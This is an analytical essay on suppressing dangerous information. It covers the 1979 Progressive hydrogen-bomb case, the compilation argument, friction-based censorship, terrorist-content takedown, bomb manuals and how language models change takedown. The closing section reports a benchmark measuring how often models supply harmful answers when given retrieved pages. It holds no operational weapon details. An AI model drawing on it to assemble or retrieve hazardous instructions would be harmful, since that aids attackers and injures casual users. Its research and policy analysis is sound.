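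Reconstruction also weakens the disparity-of-risk argument. Let *H* be the harm from a new country's hydrogen bomb, *p*₁ the probability of that harm if the article appears, and *p*₀ the probability if a court suppresses it. The benefit of the injunction is (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*H*. Warren was right that *H* is enormous, but if others can soon supply the same information, *p*₀ is close to *p*₁ and the injunction prevents little of the harm.

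The Progressive case is an imperfect example of reconstruction because some official secrets had also become public. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a secret 1956 weapons report, which the government had declassified by mistake, in the public library of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, said in a talk recorded by MPR (1979), a public radio network in Minnesota, that the report had been on the open shelves for at least three years. He also said the government had acknowledged that the report contained more secrets than Morland's article.

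Officials also suspected that Morland and Hansen had inside help. Babcock and O'Toole reported that the government had told the appeals court this about Morland, and that some officials saw similarities between Hansen's wording and the government's secret briefs. A third writer, Joe Manning of the Milwaukee Sentinel, said he had found the material for his published stories on the bomb on library shelves, but the stories repeated some of Morland's mistakes. Shared mistakes often indicate copying, but they can also come from a shared source, as Manning's editor said these did.

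Two of the Argonne physicists had clearance to read the secret briefs and could not find the supposed similarities. The Justice Department announced in 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone. Some of its lawyers thought the accidental declassifications would have spoiled any criminal case, so the decision doesn't prove there was no leak. Hansen wrote after months of publicity, which probably made his task easier than Morland's. Still, nobody has shown that either man relied on a leak, and reconstruction remains the better-supported explanation.

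### The compilation argument

The government did not claim that every fact in the article was secret. It argued that information from public sources could become dangerous enough to classify once somebody had drawn it together. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each part of the dangerous whole is already public, or follows from something public.
2. Finding the parts, recognising which ones matter and discarding the errors takes time and skill.
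3. A reader of the assembled account can skip that work, so the whole is more useful to him than the scattered parts.
4. For at least some readers who could cause serious harm, that work is a real obstacle.
5. Assembling the parts can therefore be hazardous, even if no single part is.

Warren also found that some of the concepts were new, so he did not depend on this argument alone. Morland's experience is good evidence for the second premise, because he started with encyclopedia articles that contradicted each other and needed months to reach a coherent account. The third premise follows fairly directly, provided the assembled account is right and the reader has some reason to trust it.

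The fourth premise is the most doubtful for hydrogen bombs. A government that can afford the factories can also afford a few physicists to read the literature, and anyone unable to do that reading could not build the factories either. The premise is easier to accept when someone needs little more than the information to use it, as with a design file for a 3D printer. Its strength also depends on how easily others can assemble the information, which a language model may now do on request.

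Even if all the premises hold, they don't show that suppression will work. Morland assembled the information, so someone else can too. The argument makes a much stronger case for delay than for permanent secrecy.

### The Nth Country Experiment

The government had already tested what public sources could yield. In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn later left. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after whichever country might be next to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, has collected the released government records on the experiment.

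The physicists could read open literature and use the laboratory's computers for calculations. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, because the managers worried that a raised eyebrow might reveal whether an idea was right. After about three person-years of work, they had a design for a fission weapon, the kind used in 1945. They considered it "credible without a test", and their supervisor told them it would have had roughly the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody built it, so this assessment rests on expert judgement.

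The experiment supports the first two premises of the compilation argument. The necessary knowledge was in the open literature, and three able physicists needed years to put it together. A foreign government that received their final report could have skipped most of that work. The Department of Energy evidently still thinks so, because when it released the reports, it withheld the physicists' entire bibliography, even though every publication on it was unclassified. A list of the useful sources would spare a reader much of the search.

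The result was discouraging for containment, because a government that kept all its own documents secret would still have faced a credible foreign design within three years. But the participants' supervisor placed them in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, and he doubted that just any three physicists could have succeeded. The participants also recorded "possible security leaks" at the laboratory and in the open literature. Unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, they knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

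The experiment also does not settle how useful Morland's article was, because he was writing about a different weapon, the hydrogen (thermonuclear) bomb. The participants reported that they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". This can support the government's case, since it suggests that the principles of the hydrogen bomb were harder to recover. It also supports the magazine's, because a country that learned the principles would still have had to build and test devices.

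The 1979 lawsuit makes the precautions about raised eyebrows look especially sensible. When DeVolpi and colleagues reviewed Morland's draft, they found some errors and some plausible ideas, but they could not tell how closely it described a real weapon. They thought it had almost no value to another country without official verification. The government then supplied part of that verification in its affidavits, because proving to the court that the article was dangerous meant publicly confirming that it was largely right.

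### Practical obscurity

Ten years after the Progressive case, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a similar idea about compilations in a privacy case, *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The dispute concerned "rap sheets", the FBI's summaries of people's arrests, charges and convictions. A television correspondent and a press group wanted the rap sheet of Charles Medico, whose family company allegedly had ties to organised crime. They asked only for matters of public record, and argued that Medico had hardly any privacy left in events that were already public.

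The Court disagreed. It saw a "vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and police stations and a single computerised summary. The government described the scattered records as being in "practical obscurity", meaning that anyone may look at them but few people will make the effort. The Court observed that the government would not have spent money compiling the summaries if the contents had been freely available. The same reasoning could apply to a magazine that pays a writer to investigate for six months.

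The decision strongly supports the second and third premises, and it treats friction as worth protecting. It gives much less support to an injunction like Warren's. The Court was deciding whether a statute required the government to hand over its own file, not whether a judge could forbid a private citizen to publish what he had found. In a footnote, it distinguished the statute's protection of privacy from the constitutional question and cited an earlier ruling that a state could not punish publishing a name taken from public records.

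A description of a hydrogen bomb is also slower to cause harm than a rap sheet, because a government must first spend years acting on it. A rap sheet can damage its subject as soon as an employer or neighbour reads it, so the fourth premise is easy to satisfy for rap sheets.

### Time saved and work remaining

The government's best case was that the article could help a country even if it was not a blueprint. Duane Sewell, a senior Energy Department official, swore that it might materially shorten the time a country needed to develop a hydrogen bomb. Warren pointed out that time can matter a great deal in war, since Hitler's rocket weapons came too late to change the outcome. A few years' delay could also let diplomats act or let a hostile government fall. Only five countries had hydrogen bombs 26 years after the first American success, and Warren took this as evidence that the information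 was not easy to obtain. But other countries may also have lacked the money or the motive. DeVolpi and colleagues add that a hydrogen bomb has no military value for most small countries, because simpler fission weapons are destructive enough.

The magazine replied that there was no secret to protect. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, its own account of the case, counted more than 25 earlier publications and broadcasts in the court record that had stated at least part of what the government wanted to suppress. Morland had also carried a 1970 Defense Department report which concluded that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years. On this view, secrecy mainly kept voters from understanding the weapons their government was building.

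That claim went too far, at least in early 1979. The Argonne physicists had relevant expertise and sympathised with the magazine, yet they found a couple of concepts in the draft that had not occurred to them. They had never tried to design such a weapon, and they thought any competent physicist who did try would probably arrive at the same ideas. One of the four, George Stanford, also worried that publication might remove the mystique around the bomb and prompt research that would not otherwise have begun. Sam Day, the managing editor, answered that mystique would not deter a government with the industry and the desire to build one.

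Both sides had to account for the work needed to turn a principle into a working weapon. The draft contained no sizes, proportions or exact shapes, and the physicists could not tell what else was missing. They estimated that a country starting from it would need a development programme costing billions of dollars. That remaining work limits both the harm the article could do and the protection gained by suppressing it. If recovering the ideas takes months but building the factories and running the tests takes many years, saving those months may not change when the first weapon is ready. The government's claim is strongest for a country that already has the factories but is stuck on a concept, and the government identified no such country in its public case.

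### What the absence of a new bomb can prove

*Does Censorship Make Us Safer?*, a letter to the editor from Western Washington University, points out that no evidence shows anyone built a bomb because of the article. Writing 24 years after the case, Morland counted the same five acknowledged thermonuclear powers as in 1979 and concluded that the government's witnesses had been proved wrong. His count was open to argument even then, because India had claimed a thermonuclear test in 1998, though some outside experts doubted it. The count is also now old, and North Korea made a similar claim in 2017.

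If no weapon results from publication, how strongly that counts against the government's warning depends on how much it expected publication to raise the risk. Suppose that without the article there was a 5% chance of a new thermonuclear power within 25 years, and that an alarmist thought publication would raise this to 80%. Seeing no new power in that time would be almost five times as likely (0.95/0.20) if the article made no difference as if the alarmist was right, so it would be good evidence against the alarmist. If a more cautious official thought the chance would rise only to 10%, the ratio would be 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, and the same outcome would be almost no evidence against the official.

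Warren found that publication would cause "direct, immediate and irreparable" damage, and the decades since are strong evidence against "immediate". He also found that the article could help some country develop a hydrogen weapon faster, which is much harder to refute. A secret programme might have saved a few months and then stalled for lack of money or material, or its government might never have named its sources. Nobody can separate the effect of Morland's article from that of Hansen's letter, published about two months earlier, or of the report on the library shelf at Los Alamos.

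The record is also weak evidence that openness makes the world safer. The physicist Freeman Dyson first told Morland that millions of people would suffer because of the article, but later argued that publication had taken the glory out of weapons design, so first-rate scientists would no longer compete over it. He thought it was probably no coincidence that the nuclear club had stopped growing when the secrets came out. But Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998, and the countries that stayed out of the club had other reasons, including treaties, alliances and the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material.

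## What takedown achieves when copies remain

Judge Warren worried about a reader with the money and patience of a national weapons programme. Most people who look for dangerous information make much less effort, and many of them don't plan to use it. Removing some copies can therefore change what many people read, even if it stops hardly anyone who is determined. Whether it prevents much harm depends on whether the harm would have come from casual readers or determined ones.

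### Small obstacles and large audiences

The best-known argument for partial removal comes from research on Chinese censorship. In her book *Censored* (2018), Margaret Roberts, who co-wrote the study of the Instagram block, distinguishes three methods of censorship. Fear of punishment keeps people from reading or sharing something. Flooding hides it among large amounts of other material. Friction, which Roberts compares to a tax on information, makes it harder to reach. Anyone can get past friction with some effort, but most people won't bother for a piece of political news.

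This helps explain why a firewall can be useful to the Chinese government even though anyone with a VPN can cross it. Only a minority do, and they tend to be better educated and more interested in politics than everyone else. If the government mainly wants to keep news from the wider public, it can do so without stopping them. Friction is also less likely than an open ban to set off a Streisand effect, because a slow page or a missing search result can look like a technical fault.

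The same reasoning applies to takedown. A manual that disappears from the main search results and large platforms is harder to find, even if an obscure forum still has it. People with a weak interest will look at something else or give up. Partial removal can therefore reduce the manual's readership even where the branching model predicts that erasure will fail.

A censor succeeds if friction keeps most people from reading the news. But a public safety agency trying to contain a bomb manual cares about the few readers who would use it, and they are probably the least likely to give up looking.

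### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people look for a certain manual in a year. Of these, 9,900 are casual seekers, who are curious or bored, and 100 are determined. Without takedown, they all find it. After takedown, only 10% of the casual seekers keep looking until they find it, compared with 95% of the determined ones. Suppose also that one in 10,000 casual readers tries to hurt somebody with the information, compared with one in ten determined readers.

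| | Casual | Determined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers before takedown | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Readers after takedown | 990 | 95 | 1,085 |
| Expected attempts before | 0.99 | 10 | 10.99 |
| Expected attempts after | 0.10 | 9.5 | 9.60 |

Readership falls by 89%, but the expected number of attempts falls by only 13%. The general rule is

*R* = *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂,

where *R* is the proportional fall in attempts, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of attempts that casual and determined readers would have made without takedown, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the proportions of each group that takedown stops. Here casual readers account for 9% of the attempts and determined readers for 91%, so *R* = 0.09 × 0.9 + 0.91 × 0.05, or about 0.13. An attempt by a determined person is also more likely to succeed. If we counted successful attacks instead of attempts, the fall would be even closer to 5%.

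The result depends heavily on how dangerous the casual readers are. If one in 500 of them tried to use the information, they would account for about two-thirds of the attempts, and the same takedown would prevent 61% of the total. That rate could be realistic for explosives, which a teenager might experiment with because he happened to come across the instructions. It is much less realistic for an attack that needs months of preparation, because anyone that committed would also spend an afternoon looking for another copy.

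The example leaves out that takedown will delay some determined seekers who still succeed, and that their extra searching or asking around may draw police attention. A casual reader can also become a determined one, especially if what he reads is meant to recruit him.

### Who has to find the page

The value of friction also depends on whether the harmful material needs an audience. Phishing sites, which imitate a bank or another company to steal passwords, need one. Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson, in *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime*, interviewed 24 people who remove criminal websites for a living or respond to requests to remove them. Together they had taken down about 1.3 million sites. Criminals can replace a phishing site cheaply, and some targeted companies ignore sites that seem unlikely to do much damage. But a phishing site can't steal passwords while it is offline, so even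 imperfect takedown prevents some thefts.

Criminal marketplaces are also vulnerable to takedown because buyers and sellers rely on a site's reputation. Each marketplace therefore usually keeps to a single site, and a replacement has to win back users' trust. A manual depends less on reputation and a steady stream of visitors, since it can still help someone who finds it after it has gone unread for a year.

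Practice also seems to matter. The six police interviewees had taken part in about 3,000 takedowns in total, and the five from specialist companies in about a million. Hutchings and colleagues warn that organisations count takedowns differently, but still conclude that the police are far less effective and should either improve or hire someone else to do the work.

The best measurements of takedown come from studies of terrorist propaganda. Like a phishing site and unlike a manual, propaganda has to reach people who were not already looking for it, so these results probably overstate what takedown can do against a manual.

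### Islamic State on Twitter

Islamic State (IS), the jihadist group that controlled much of Iraq and Syria in the mid-2010s, once used Twitter openly. Berger and Morgan's *ISIS Twitter Census* found at least 46,000 accounts of overt supporters in late 2014, with an average of 1,004 followers each. Twitter began suspending these accounts aggressively late that year.

*Disrupting Daesh* (Conway, Khawaja and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect by comparing IS supporters on Twitter with supporters of other jihadist groups there. Dublin City University's summary, *Research finds social media disruption impacting on Islamic State propaganda*, gives the sample as 722 pro-IS accounts with 57,574 tweets and 451 other accounts with 62,156. Twitter suspended a quarter of the pro-IS accounts almost immediately, while only 1% of the others faced any disruption in their first five days.

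The other jihadists sent six times as many tweets as the pro-IS accounts, followed four times as many accounts and gained 13 times as many followers. The tweet ratio may compare medians. It can't compare means, because the totals work out at about 80 tweets per pro-IS account and 138 per account in the other group. The difference in followers is easier to interpret, because accounts need time to gain followers and about a quarter of the pro-IS accounts had very little time.

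The comparison can't isolate the effect of the suspensions, because the groups differed in their aims and audiences, and IS was losing territory during these years, which may have cost it supporters. But there is separate evidence that the suspensions themselves had an effect. Macdonald, Grinnell and colleagues (2019), in *Daesh, Twitter and the Social Media Ecosystem*, cite a study by Berger and Perez of users who kept opening new accounts after Twitter suspended them. These users lost most of their followers, and their networks continued to shrink even when Twitter eased the pressure. A suspended user can post a file again from a new account within seconds but can't transfer followers that easily.

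Links still got through. Over 24 hours in April 2017, Conway and colleagues followed 153 pro-IS accounts that shared links to official propaganda. Twitter suspended 65% of the accounts within 17 hours, but a reader needs only a moment to follow a link and save the material, and the remaining accounts lasted longer.

Macdonald and colleagues studied the links in more detail by collecting English-language Twitter posts that mentioned any of nine issues of *Rumiyah*, an IS online magazine, within three weeks of the issue's release. The 11,520 original posts with links came from 1,493 accounts and led to 244 sites, including many file-sharing services. By the end of the collection period, Twitter had suspended about 99% of the accounts that linked to the most popular of these services. The typical distributor was a throwaway account, often less than a day old, with few or no followers. Macdonald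 and colleagues conclude that Twitter largely frustrated attempts to spread the magazine on its platform.

Some of the links went to news reports about the magazine rather than the magazine itself, and Macdonald and colleagues argue that some of this coverage amplified its message. A removal policy aimed at IS accounts does not affect such coverage. The number of posts also does not reliably indicate how many people were involved, because just nine accounts, all using a link service common among automated networks, produced almost a third of the posts.

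IS supporters moved most of their community to Telegram, a messaging service, and used Twitter to point people elsewhere. They posted copies of a single item at dozens of addresses on file-sharing sites, so removing one made little difference. Roughly as Roberts's theory predicts, people who already supported the group could find its new channels, while ordinary Twitter users became less likely to see its propaganda by accident. The authorities also found the scattered material harder to track.

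Conway and colleagues found that Twitter's concentration on IS left other violent jihadists fairly free to operate. If some readers switched to those groups, total exposure fell by less than the IS figures suggest. The study measured accounts and followers, not recruitment or attacks, so it does not show whether takedown reduced terrorism.

### The European one-hour rule

Twitter chose whom to suspend under its own rules. Since June 2022, the European Union's regulation on terrorist content online has let national authorities order a hosting company to remove an item or block access to it throughout the EU within one hour. The regulation covers propaganda and also instructions for making explosives or other weapons for terrorist purposes.

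The most recent evidence comes from the Netherlands, where the justice ministry's research centre, WODC, commissioned the consultancy Ecorys to assess how the Dutch authority has used the power. The resulting *Evaluation of Implementation Act on the Regulation on Terrorist Content Online* (2026) draws on documents, 28 interviews, two workshops and comparisons with Germany, Ireland and Sweden. The authority issued about 330 orders in 2024 and 2025. Companies obeyed almost all of them within the hour, and the authority never had to fine anyone.

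This is strong evidence of compliance, but companies could obey nearly every order while most terrorist material stayed online. The Dutch authority issued about a fifth of all orders in the EU, which implies a total of roughly 1,650 over two years. Its staff search without automated tools and probably find only part of what exists. About three-quarters of what they flag never leads to an order, either because its legality is unclear or because someone else has already removed it. Companies with no office or representative in the EU are harder to reach, and a distributor who knows this can choose one of them.

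The one-hour limit may matter less than it seems, because it starts when the company receives the order. Before that, the authority has to find the item, assess it legally and check with the police that removing it won't spoil an investigation. The branching model depends on the total time a copy stays up. As an invented example, suppose finding an item takes ten days and the legal and police checks take two. If the company used to respond in a day and now responds in an hour, the total falls from 13 days to about 12, a reduction of about 7%. Faster detection would reduce the total much more, because finding the item takes most of that time.

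The Dutch evaluators could not tell whether the material became harder to find overall, because nobody had measured how much of it was available before the law took effect. They also point out that terrorist content often moves to other platforms or into closed and encrypted groups that the regulation doesn't cover. They consider it plausible that the law makes some kinds of terrorist content less visible, but they found no way to connect it with any change in national security.

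Member states began using the regulation at different times, but comparing them would not easily settle the matter because an order from any one of them applies across the EU. People in a country that had issued no orders could still benefit from other countries' orders. A more useful test might have ordinary volunteers search for a fixed list of known items every few months and record how many they found and how long it took. This would measure friction directly, but it would not show who gave up.

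### When lawful posts disappear

A removal system can also take down material it should have left up. The regulation exempts material shared for education, journalism, art or research, and it does not treat radical or controversial political views as terrorism. Reviewers have to judge these exceptions from context, because the same video may be propaganda on one account and evidence of a war crime on another.

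The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) examined this for the European Commission, which had scheduled its own evaluation of the regulation for 2026. FRA's *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026) relies mainly on interviews with 62 people from national authorities, hosting companies, universities and civil society groups. FRA found that the rules are hard to interpret and create a risk of over-removal. It also found that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny.

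The Dutch evaluation found no sign of systematic over-removal, but both findings could easily be true because the two covered different kinds of removal. The Dutch authority issued a few hundred orders after several people had reviewed each case. FRA also considered voluntary requests to platforms and the platforms' own moderation, which often happens faster and with less legal checking.

Neither is very secure. FRA did its interviews in the second half of 2024, when many authorities had barely started using the regulation, and only a few hosting companies agreed to take part. Interviews can reveal a risk but not how often the harm occurs. In the Netherlands, nobody has appealed against an order, so no court has reviewed the authority's decisions. This might mean that the authority makes few mistakes, or that people who lose a lawful post don't know how to appeal or are reluctant to argue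 publicly that their post wasn't terrorism.

The Dutch evaluators recommend automated detection as a priority. It would speed up the slowest part of the process, but it would also make mistakes more common unless people checked the results. Suppose a platform receives a million uploads, 100 of which are terrorist content, and its detector catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 99 items correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly, so over 90% of the flagged items would be innocent. These figures are invented, but even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare.

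Over-removal can also reduce safety. Researchers and journalists lose material they need to understand attacks, and communities whose ordinary posts are removed may become less willing to report real threats. Language model providers face a similar trade-off when a model refuses harmless questions.

### Manuals found with suspects

Bomb manuals fit the definition of dangerous information better than most propaganda does. In 1996, the year after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, Congress asked the Attorney General to find out how easily people could get such manuals and whether terrorists had used them. The US Department of Justice (1997) found that they were easy to get. A quick search of the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications devoted largely to bomb-making, and a single website listed more than 110 texts. Some of the sources were military, farming or engineering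 manuals with legitimate purposes.

The best-known manual in the report is *The Anarchist Cookbook*, a 1971 book on explosives, drugs and sabotage. William Powell wrote it as a teenager and later wanted it out of print, but his publisher owned the copyright and kept selling it. Investigators found a copy in the home of Walter Leroy Moody, who murdered a federal judge with a bomb. Another bomber had consulted the book in a police academy's library.

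On the second part of the question, the department relied mostly on manuals that investigators found with suspects. It treated possession of a manual as strong circumstantial evidence that the suspect had used it, but admitted that some cases lacked direct proof. Between 1985 and June 1996, agents of the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms investigating at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered bomb-making literature that had come from the internet.

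A few cases show that some criminals not only possess published instructions but use them. A suspect in Kansas admitted that he had built his device from information in a popular magazine's article about the Moody investigation. In Oklahoma, the FBI arrested three people who had been following a manual to make a bomb for an attack on a civil rights organisation. The Kansas case shows how hard it would be to remove every useful source, since the suspect's information came from reporting on a crime rather than a manual.

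Still, finding a manual on a suspect's shelf does not prove that he would have failed without it. He may have learned from something else, or bought the book after deciding what to build. The department also looked only at people who had come to police attention. To estimate how much a manual increases the risk, it would have needed to know how many people owned one and did nothing, and how similar people behaved without one.

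The department said it had no data on how much of the increase in bombings, if any, came from the availability of instructions. The FBI counted almost four times as many bombing incidents nationally in 1994 as in 1984, a period in which computer networks made manuals easier to find, but it had not tried to link the two trends. The department relied on investigators' experience to forecast that manuals would continue to play a significant role.

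By contrast, the department knew of no working nuclear device that anyone had built from published information, but it had counted about 117 threats to set one off since 1970. Roughly half of these included sketches or phrases from public sources, including novels. Publication had evidently helped some people make their threats more convincing.

In August 1996, two boys aged 11 and 14 were badly burned when an incendiary mixture they were trying to make from online instructions caught fire. Their case is probably the best argument for friction in this report. They fit the description of casual seekers much better than Moody does, and a takedown that left copies on less visible sites might well have kept the instructions from them. A count of terrorist attacks would not include this benefit.

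### Punishing the teacher and leaving the text

The report's main legal conclusion was that Congress could not simply ban the manuals. Gillman, Graber and Whittington's reprinted excerpt, *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information (1997)*, gives the reasoning. The First Amendment protects most publication of lawfully obtained facts, even when the publisher can foresee that some reader will misuse them. It gives much less protection to speech that forms part of a crime, such as explaining to a particular accomplice how to carry it out.

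Existing criminal law covered some of that second category but left gaps. A conspiracy charge requires an agreement, so a seller who knows about the plan but doesn't care what happens may escape it. Aiding and abetting normally requires that somebody has committed the crime. A person could therefore teach a would-be bomber and avoid both charges if the police arrested the bomber before he acted.

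Senator Dianne Feinstein had already proposed a law to close these gaps. The Senate approved versions of it in 1995 and 1996, but House and Senate negotiators removed it both times. The first time, they replaced it with the request for the report. The department suggested changes to make the proposal easier to defend, and Congress passed the law in 1999 as section 842(p) of title 18 of the United States Code.

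As the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* explains, the section covers teaching, demonstrating or distributing information about making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction. It applies in two situations:

- the person intends someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence;
- the person knows that a particular recipient intends to use it for such a crime.

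Sharing the same page can therefore be legal in one case and criminal in another. A publisher may print an encyclopedia article on explosives, and a library may lend it, but someone who copies it for a man who has just described his plan to bomb an office can go to prison. The hardest case is someone who posts a manual publicly, hoping that somebody will use it. The department thought that the government could punish that person, but warned that it might struggle to prove that intent.

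This approach avoids most of the problems of over-removal because it doesn't restrict textbooks, research or ordinary curiosity. But it has almost no effect on the supply of manuals, and the 50 publications in the Library of Congress could stay there. The law may discourage people from helping a known plotter in person, which matters because a teacher, unlike a book, can answer questions and correct mistakes. It doesn't make it any harder to learn from a manual without speaking to anyone.

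### Europol's requests to remove explosives manuals

In February 2022, Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinated an action against material about chemicals that people can use to make explosives. Specialists from nine countries assessed 563 items on 106 websites and platforms, according to HSToday. The items included manuals and tutorials shared by supporters of jihadist, right-wing and left-wing groups.

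Europol cannot order their removal. It sends a referral, which asks the company to check the item against the company's own rules. Europol's *2022 EU Internet Referral Unit Transparency Report* (2024) states that referrals "are not enforceable acts". The unit assessed 21,061 items of all kinds as suitable for referral that year, on 143 platforms. Those figures do not show how many items were removed.

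The outcome for the explosives manuals is unclear. The National's *European police uncover online sites with bomb making tips* (2022) reported that nobody could yet say how many had been blocked. The items were scattered, at about five per site on average, so Europol needed many separate companies to cooperate.

In a later action, Europol (2026) announced that investigators had referred 17,298 links to terrorist audio propaganda on 40 platforms. Riehle reports that companies had removed 77% of the material so far, a high rate for a voluntary system. If companies removed explosives manuals at the same rate, about 130 of the 563 items would have stayed online. That might be few enough that a curious teenager would find none, but someone planning an attack would need only one that worked.

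## What changes when a model writes the instructions

Europol's specialists assessed 563 items, all on websites or platforms, so Europol could report each one to the company in charge. A language model's answer in a private chat usually has no public address, and the person who asked for it has read it before anyone else could object. Takedown therefore does much less against generated instructions. But a company that runs the model on its own computers can control it in ways that a publisher can't control a manual.

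### A manual and an answer compared

A manual has fixed wording, so hash matching can find it and a takedown notice can identify it, but a model's wording varies from one answer to the next. If a model had two suitable options for each token in a 500-token answer, it could produce 2^500 different texts, or about 3 × 10^150. Most would mean roughly the same thing, but a database of cryptographic hashes would need a separate entry for each. A classifier, a program that sorts texts by subject, can catch new wordings, but it will also flag some harmless texts.

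Anyone who finds a manual on a website can read it, including researchers and police officers who might report it. A model normally writes each answer anew for a single user. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, note that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has no reposting or follower system like those that spread harmful posts on social media. This limits how far an answer spreads, but it also makes outsiders unlikely to see it and complain.

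Someone writing a manual has to guess what readers already know, while a model can adjust to what the user seems to understand. A model can also translate foreign texts and combine several sources, doing some of the work that the compilation argument treats as an obstacle. Because it can answer follow-up questions, it can make old copies more useful as well. Someone who saved a manual before its takedown might paste in a confusing passage and ask for an explanation.

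A model's answer may also be wrong. Lorente and Gardhouse warn that ChatGPT can give incorrect health advice in an authoritative tone, and the same could happen with chemistry. Everyone who reads a manual sees the same mistakes, so readers can compare results and warn each other, much as Gatalog's users tested its draft files. A mistake in a generated answer may occur only once, with nobody else to check it. Asking the model why a step failed may reveal the mistake or produce another confident error. Such errors may spoil some attacks, but they could also injure curious users like the two boys in 1996. Only experiments on uplift, the increase in what people can do with a model's help, can show whether these advantages outweigh the errors.

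### What an order could remove

If ten websites host the same file of dangerous instructions, an order to one host removes one copy and leaves nine. Orders to all ten would stop people from finding the file at those addresses, but anyone who had saved it could post it again.

In the second, a hosted model can write equivalent instructions, partly from what it learned in training and partly from pages it finds online. An authority could aim an order at several targets:

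| Target | What removal would stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A saved answer | The user rereading or sharing it from that account | Any copy the user made, and the model's ability to write another answer |
| The training documents | Future models learning from them, if developers leave them out | The weights of existing models |
| A web page the model retrieves | The model using that page in new answers | Other copies of the page, and what the model learned in training |
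| The weights on the provider's computers | All answers from that model | Other models, including the provider's own |
| The hosted service | Public use of the model through that provider | The weights, which the provider could put back into service |

Deleting the weights or closing the service would work best against this model, but it would also end every harmless use, which is a lot to give up to contain one hazard. Developers can instead try to change the weights so that the model no longer shows the knowledge. Neither approach affects weights that other people have already downloaded.

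Deleting saved answers would achieve very little. Suppose 1,000 people ask for these instructions over a year and the model gives them to 200. If the provider deletes each saved answer after a day, it stores an average of only 200/365, or about 0.55, at any time. Counting surviving copies would greatly overstate the success of takedown, because all 200 people have read the instructions. If the provider instead adds a filter halfway through the year that blocks 90% of these answers, the number of readers falls to about 110.

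The number of surviving copies of the file on ten websites gives some idea of how easily the next reader will find one. For a model, a better measure is how often people who ask for the instructions get a working answer.

### What the provider can see

A publisher who sells a bomb manual rarely learns who reads it or why. A website operator may know a little more from its visitor logs. The provider of a hosted model receives the request and can check it before the model answers. The request may include a lot of context, such as a plan to bomb an office.

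If the provider later discovers that a type of question gets dangerous answers, it can also change its rules to block such answers for all users, including those who received them before. Defense Distributed had no such control over pistol files that people had already downloaded.

Investigators could also use a chat log to learn which step a suspect asked about and whether the answer was correct, whereas finding a manual with him doesn't prove that he used it. Finally, the provider can close the account of someone who keeps asking for dangerous information. He may open another account or switch to a different service, but that takes extra effort.

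All of this reduces privacy. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and legal troubles, and a system that looks for bomb-makers has to examine these conversations too. A library reader can take a chemistry book off the shelf without telling anyone why, but a chatbot user may get a better answer by explaining why they are asking, and the explanation goes into the record. Novelists, chemists and worried parents may ask some of the same questions as an attacker, and they may stop asking if they expect somebody to review the conversation.

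The loss of privacy depends on how much data the provider keeps. An automated filter can check a request and then discard it, which is less intrusive than storing it for years. But a filter that keeps no records will miss someone who spreads a project across many conversations that each look innocent. According to Lorente and Gardhouse, OpenAI keeps temporary chats for 30 days, while how long it keeps other personal information depends on the information's purpose and sometimes on the user's settings. Keeping data longer gives investigators more evidence, but it also exposes more data to theft and government demands.

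Closing accounts can also discourage useful research. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested how language models respond to harmful questions, but left out commercial models because they feared the providers would ban their accounts for breaking the terms of service.

### When the model searches the web

The study concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds documents relevant to a request and adds their text to the request, so that the model can use them in its answer. A model may remember few details from any one training document, but a retrieved page supplies them directly. Removing web pages can therefore still affect what a model tells its users.

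Indira Saravanan and Fraser put 346 harmful questions, on subjects from fraud to explosives, to five fairly small models that anyone can download. Wikipedia articles answer each question at least in part. The researchers tested every model on every question under four conditions: with no documents, with an article containing the answer, with articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with unrelated articles on harmless subjects. They chose the documents themselves because a poor search program might miss the harmful article and make a model look safer than it is.

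Another language model then judged whether each response gave at least part of the expected harmful information. The results were as follows, in percent:

| Model | No documents | Answer supplied | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
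| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

If a host takes down the page with the answer but leaves related pages online, the model moves from the "answer supplied" condition to the "same topic" condition. The average across the five models then falls from 66% to 12%, which looks like a large benefit from takedown.

Part of that fall comes from the design of the test. When the models received documents, the prompt told them to answer only from those documents, so a model that followed the prompt would not answer from memory even if it could. The average without documents, 17%, is a better guide to what these models will provide from memory. Larger commercial models have probably memorized more, so removing a page may affect their answers less.

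On the real web, removing one of the ten copies in the earlier example would achieve little if the search program could still find any of the other nine. A search company can help by dropping all ten from its results. ChatGPT relies partly on outside search providers, as Lorente and Gardhouse explain, so one provider's decision to drop a page could keep it out of many answers even while it stays online.

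Takedown is not a realistic option for much of the material in this test, because the answers came from Wikipedia and the EU's rules on terrorist content exempt educational material. The provider would instead have to filter what its model retrieves or how it responds.

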